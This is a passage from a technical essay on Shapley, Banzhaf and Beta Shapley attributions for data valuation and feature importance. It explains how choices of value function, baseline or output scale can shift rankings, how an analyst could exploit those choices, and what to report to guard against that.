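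One of their regression tests supports this suspicion. On a fixed test set, $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcomes. The points for $R^2$ and mean squared error must therefore lie exactly on a line under every semivalue, so $R_{500}$ should always be 1. But the published figures for the California housing data are 0.70 for Shapley, 0.67 for Beta(4, 1) and 0.81 for Banzhaf. Something other than the change of measure must have moved these rankings, and it may account for part of Banzhaf's lead elsewhere.

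A smaller experiment kept accuracy as the measure but replaced logistic regression with a neural network. On the Heart dataset, the correlation between the two learners' rankings was 0.93 for Banzhaf and 0.65 for Shapley. On Breast and Wind, the Banzhaf and Shapley correlations were within about 0.05 of each other. The Shapley correlations had standard errors of up to 0.21.

### Moving value by rescoring coalitions

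Diehl and Wilson observe that a learning task determines how to train on the full dataset but not how to score many of the other coalitions. They study three families of value functions that identify the same model as best but assign different values to the training points.

- Small coalitions: any coalition below a threshold gets the score of an untrained model. Ordinary least squares with 100 covariates has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to choose some fallback.
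- Rescaled scores: an increasing function of the score selects the same model. Their test compares mean squared error with its square root.
- Error costs: the score is the true positive rate minus a cost times the false positive rate. They vary the cost from 1 to 1.5.

The experiments covered three classification and two regression datasets and measured, for each training point, the gap between its best and worst result within a family. Payments were Shapley values scaled so that the average point receives 1. On the Credit dataset, varying the small-coalition threshold between zero and 10% of the data changed the median point's payment by about 5, and some payments by as much as 15. The Shapley total doesn't depend on the threshold, so raising one contributor's payment lowers what others receive. The changes look larger when the trained model barely beats the untrained one, because the average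 payment, which serves as the unit, is then small.

Across all datasets and families, between 2% and 5% of the points could pass or fail a filter that removes the lowest tenth, depending on the value function. That equals a fifth to a half of the number of points removed.

A dishonest valuator can search these families with little computation. To search over thresholds, the valuator stores the average score by coalition size with and without each point, replaces the averages below the threshold with the fallback, and recomputes the values. This requires no further training. For error costs, a group's total value changes linearly with the cost, so one end of the allowed range is always best for the group, and the valuator only has to compare the totals at the two ends.

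A more flexible version chooses the fallback separately for each coalition size. The total value of a group $P$ is

$$\sum_{i \in P} \phi_i = \sum_{S} \left[\, \ell\, p_{k-1} - (|P| - \ell)\, p_k \,\right] v(S),$$

where $k$ is the size of $S$ and $\ell$ is the number of group members in it. (The coefficients in the paper's proof and in its pseudocode differ from these and from each other, so a programmer should copy neither.) Because the total is a sum over sizes, the valuator can pick the best fallback for each size on its own. Ten sizes with three options each allow 59,049 value functions, but finding the best one takes only 30 comparisons.

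Each choice in such a search can look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who sees only the final value function would have trouble spotting the manipulation. Fixing the value function before computing any values removes most of the opportunity to manipulate the result. An honest analyst can also run the search in both directions and report the range for each contributor.

### Which weights are exposed to tiny coalitions

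A fallback score for coalitions with fewer than $k$ members affects only the marginal contributions of players who join those coalitions. If the fallback score is zero, a player who joins fewer than $k-1$ others contributes nothing, and one who joins exactly $k-1$ others gets credit for the new coalition's whole score. The fallback therefore affects the share of a rule's weight that falls on joining fewer than $k$ others, which is $k/n$ for Shapley.

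| Rule | 100 players, joining fewer than ten | 10 players, joining fewer than two |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 79% | 88% |
| Beta(4, 1) | 34% | 54% |
| Shapley | 10% | 20% |
| Banzhaf | practically 0 | 2% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |

This agrees with Diehl and Wilson, who found Shapley rankings especially unstable when they changed the threshold and Banzhaf rankings very stable. It also shows a drawback of Beta Shapley, since the rules that did best at finding wrong labels in Kwon and Zou's experiments depend most on how the analyst scores tiny training sets. The opendataval package ignores coalitions of fewer than five points by default. With 200 training points, this setting affects 32% of the weight of Beta(16, 1) but only 2.5% of Shapley's.

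Banzhaf weights limit the effect of small coalitions' values only when there are many players. In the four-feature model, suppose the analyst decides that one feature is too few to run the model on and sets $v(\{a\})$ and $v(\{d\})$ to 0 instead of 10 and 7.

| Rule | Before: $a, b, c, d$ | After: $a, b, c, d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 28, 18, 8, 7 | 26.1, 19.4, 9.4, 6.1 |
| Banzhaf | 26, 16, 6, 7 | 25.6, 18.1, 8.1, 7.4 |
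| Beta(4, 1) | 15.6, 5.6, 1.6, 7 | 10.6, 7.2, 3.2, 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 54, 44, 24, 7 | 54, 44, 24, 7 |

Under Banzhaf, $c$ moves ahead of $d$, while Shapley keeps its order. Under Beta(4, 1), $b$ moves ahead of $d$.

### Stability under one change is not a justification

Banzhaf values were stable under the small-coalition fallback but not under the other two families. When Diehl and Wilson rescaled the score or varied the error costs, Banzhaf rankings changed about as much as Shapley rankings.

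The error-cost result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Tamine and colleagues, because both concern the same kind of change. A true positive rate minus a cost times a false positive rate is a weighted sum of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. If half the test cases are positive, raising the cost from 1 to 1.5 turns the direction by only about 4 degrees, which should have little effect on points that lie near a line. The two papers used different datasets, and one averaged over all directions while the other took each point's worst case over 100 costs. Until someone runs both tests on the same data, Banzhaf's stability under changes of performance measure needs to be checked for each dataset.

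Even if the result were reliably stable, that would not show that the weights are right. Leave-one-out is unaffected by any fallback value for small coalitions, and rescaling the score never changes its ranking, since it compares every player's removal with the same full set. Yet it was the worst rule at finding wrong labels in Kwon and Zou's tests. A rule can be stable because it ignores the coalitions whose values changed, and whether those coalitions should count depends on what the user wants to know.

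An attribution that is stable across weights can also still depend on the value function. For example, the baseline with $a = 1$, which earlier reduced the Shapley value of $a$ to 0, reduces every other semivalue of $a$ to 0 as well. A lender could hide the influence of a sensitive feature by choosing such a baseline, and comparing attributions across weights would not reveal it.

### What carries over to features

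Both papers measure effects on training points, so the size of the shifts and the ranking of the rules don't carry over to features. The reasoning about weights does carry over, because it uses only the formula for a semivalue. So does the method of searching for a favourable value function, because it relies on linearity in $v$, which also holds for features. Diehl and Wilson note that Shapley values for features depend on how the analyst removes a feature, a choice for which there are few standards.

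The treatment of absent features plays the same role as the fallback does for training data, but it affects more coalitions. A new baseline can change the output for every coalition except the full one, and it also changes the reference prediction. Leave-one-out is no longer unaffected, because removing even one feature requires a replacement value, and no choice of weights makes a feature attribution independent of the baseline.

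With a marginal average, an analyst who keeps the separate results for each background row can see how much each attribution varies across rows without running the model again. The reported attribution is the average of these results, so someone who wanted the lowest possible attribution for a feature would choose a single row as the background. An unusually small or oddly selected background is therefore a reason to ask how it was chosen. When features are strongly dependent, the analyst can also repeat the calculation with the conditional average, though this measures something different.

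Choosing the scale of the output corresponds to rescaling the score. A classifier can report a probability or its log-odds, and both order the predictions in the same way, but the choice of scale can change the ranking of the features. In the four-feature model, explaining the square root of the output gives Shapley values of 3.95 for $a$, 1.63 for $b$, 0.59 for $c$ and 1.65 for $d$, which moves $d$ from last place to second. Only two pairs switch order, $b$ with $d$ and $c$ with $d$, and both were already sensitive to the weights.

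### What to report

A semivalue attribution should come with the following information:

- Value function: the output and its scale, the treatment of absent features, and the baseline or background rows. For training data, give the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the score for coalitions too small to train on.
- Weights: the rule, its parameters, and the reason for choosing it. State whether the analyst chose it before seeing the attributions.
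- Total and gap: the sum of the attributions, the prediction minus the baseline, and the difference between them.
- Estimation error: the number of model evaluations, the sampling method, and intervals for the attributions and for any close comparisons.
- Unstable pairs: the pairs that change order under other weights, with the value of $t$ where they cross, and the pairs that change under a second reasonable value function. For the example, the first part would read "$b$ and $d$ at 0.27, $c$ and $d$ at 0.54".
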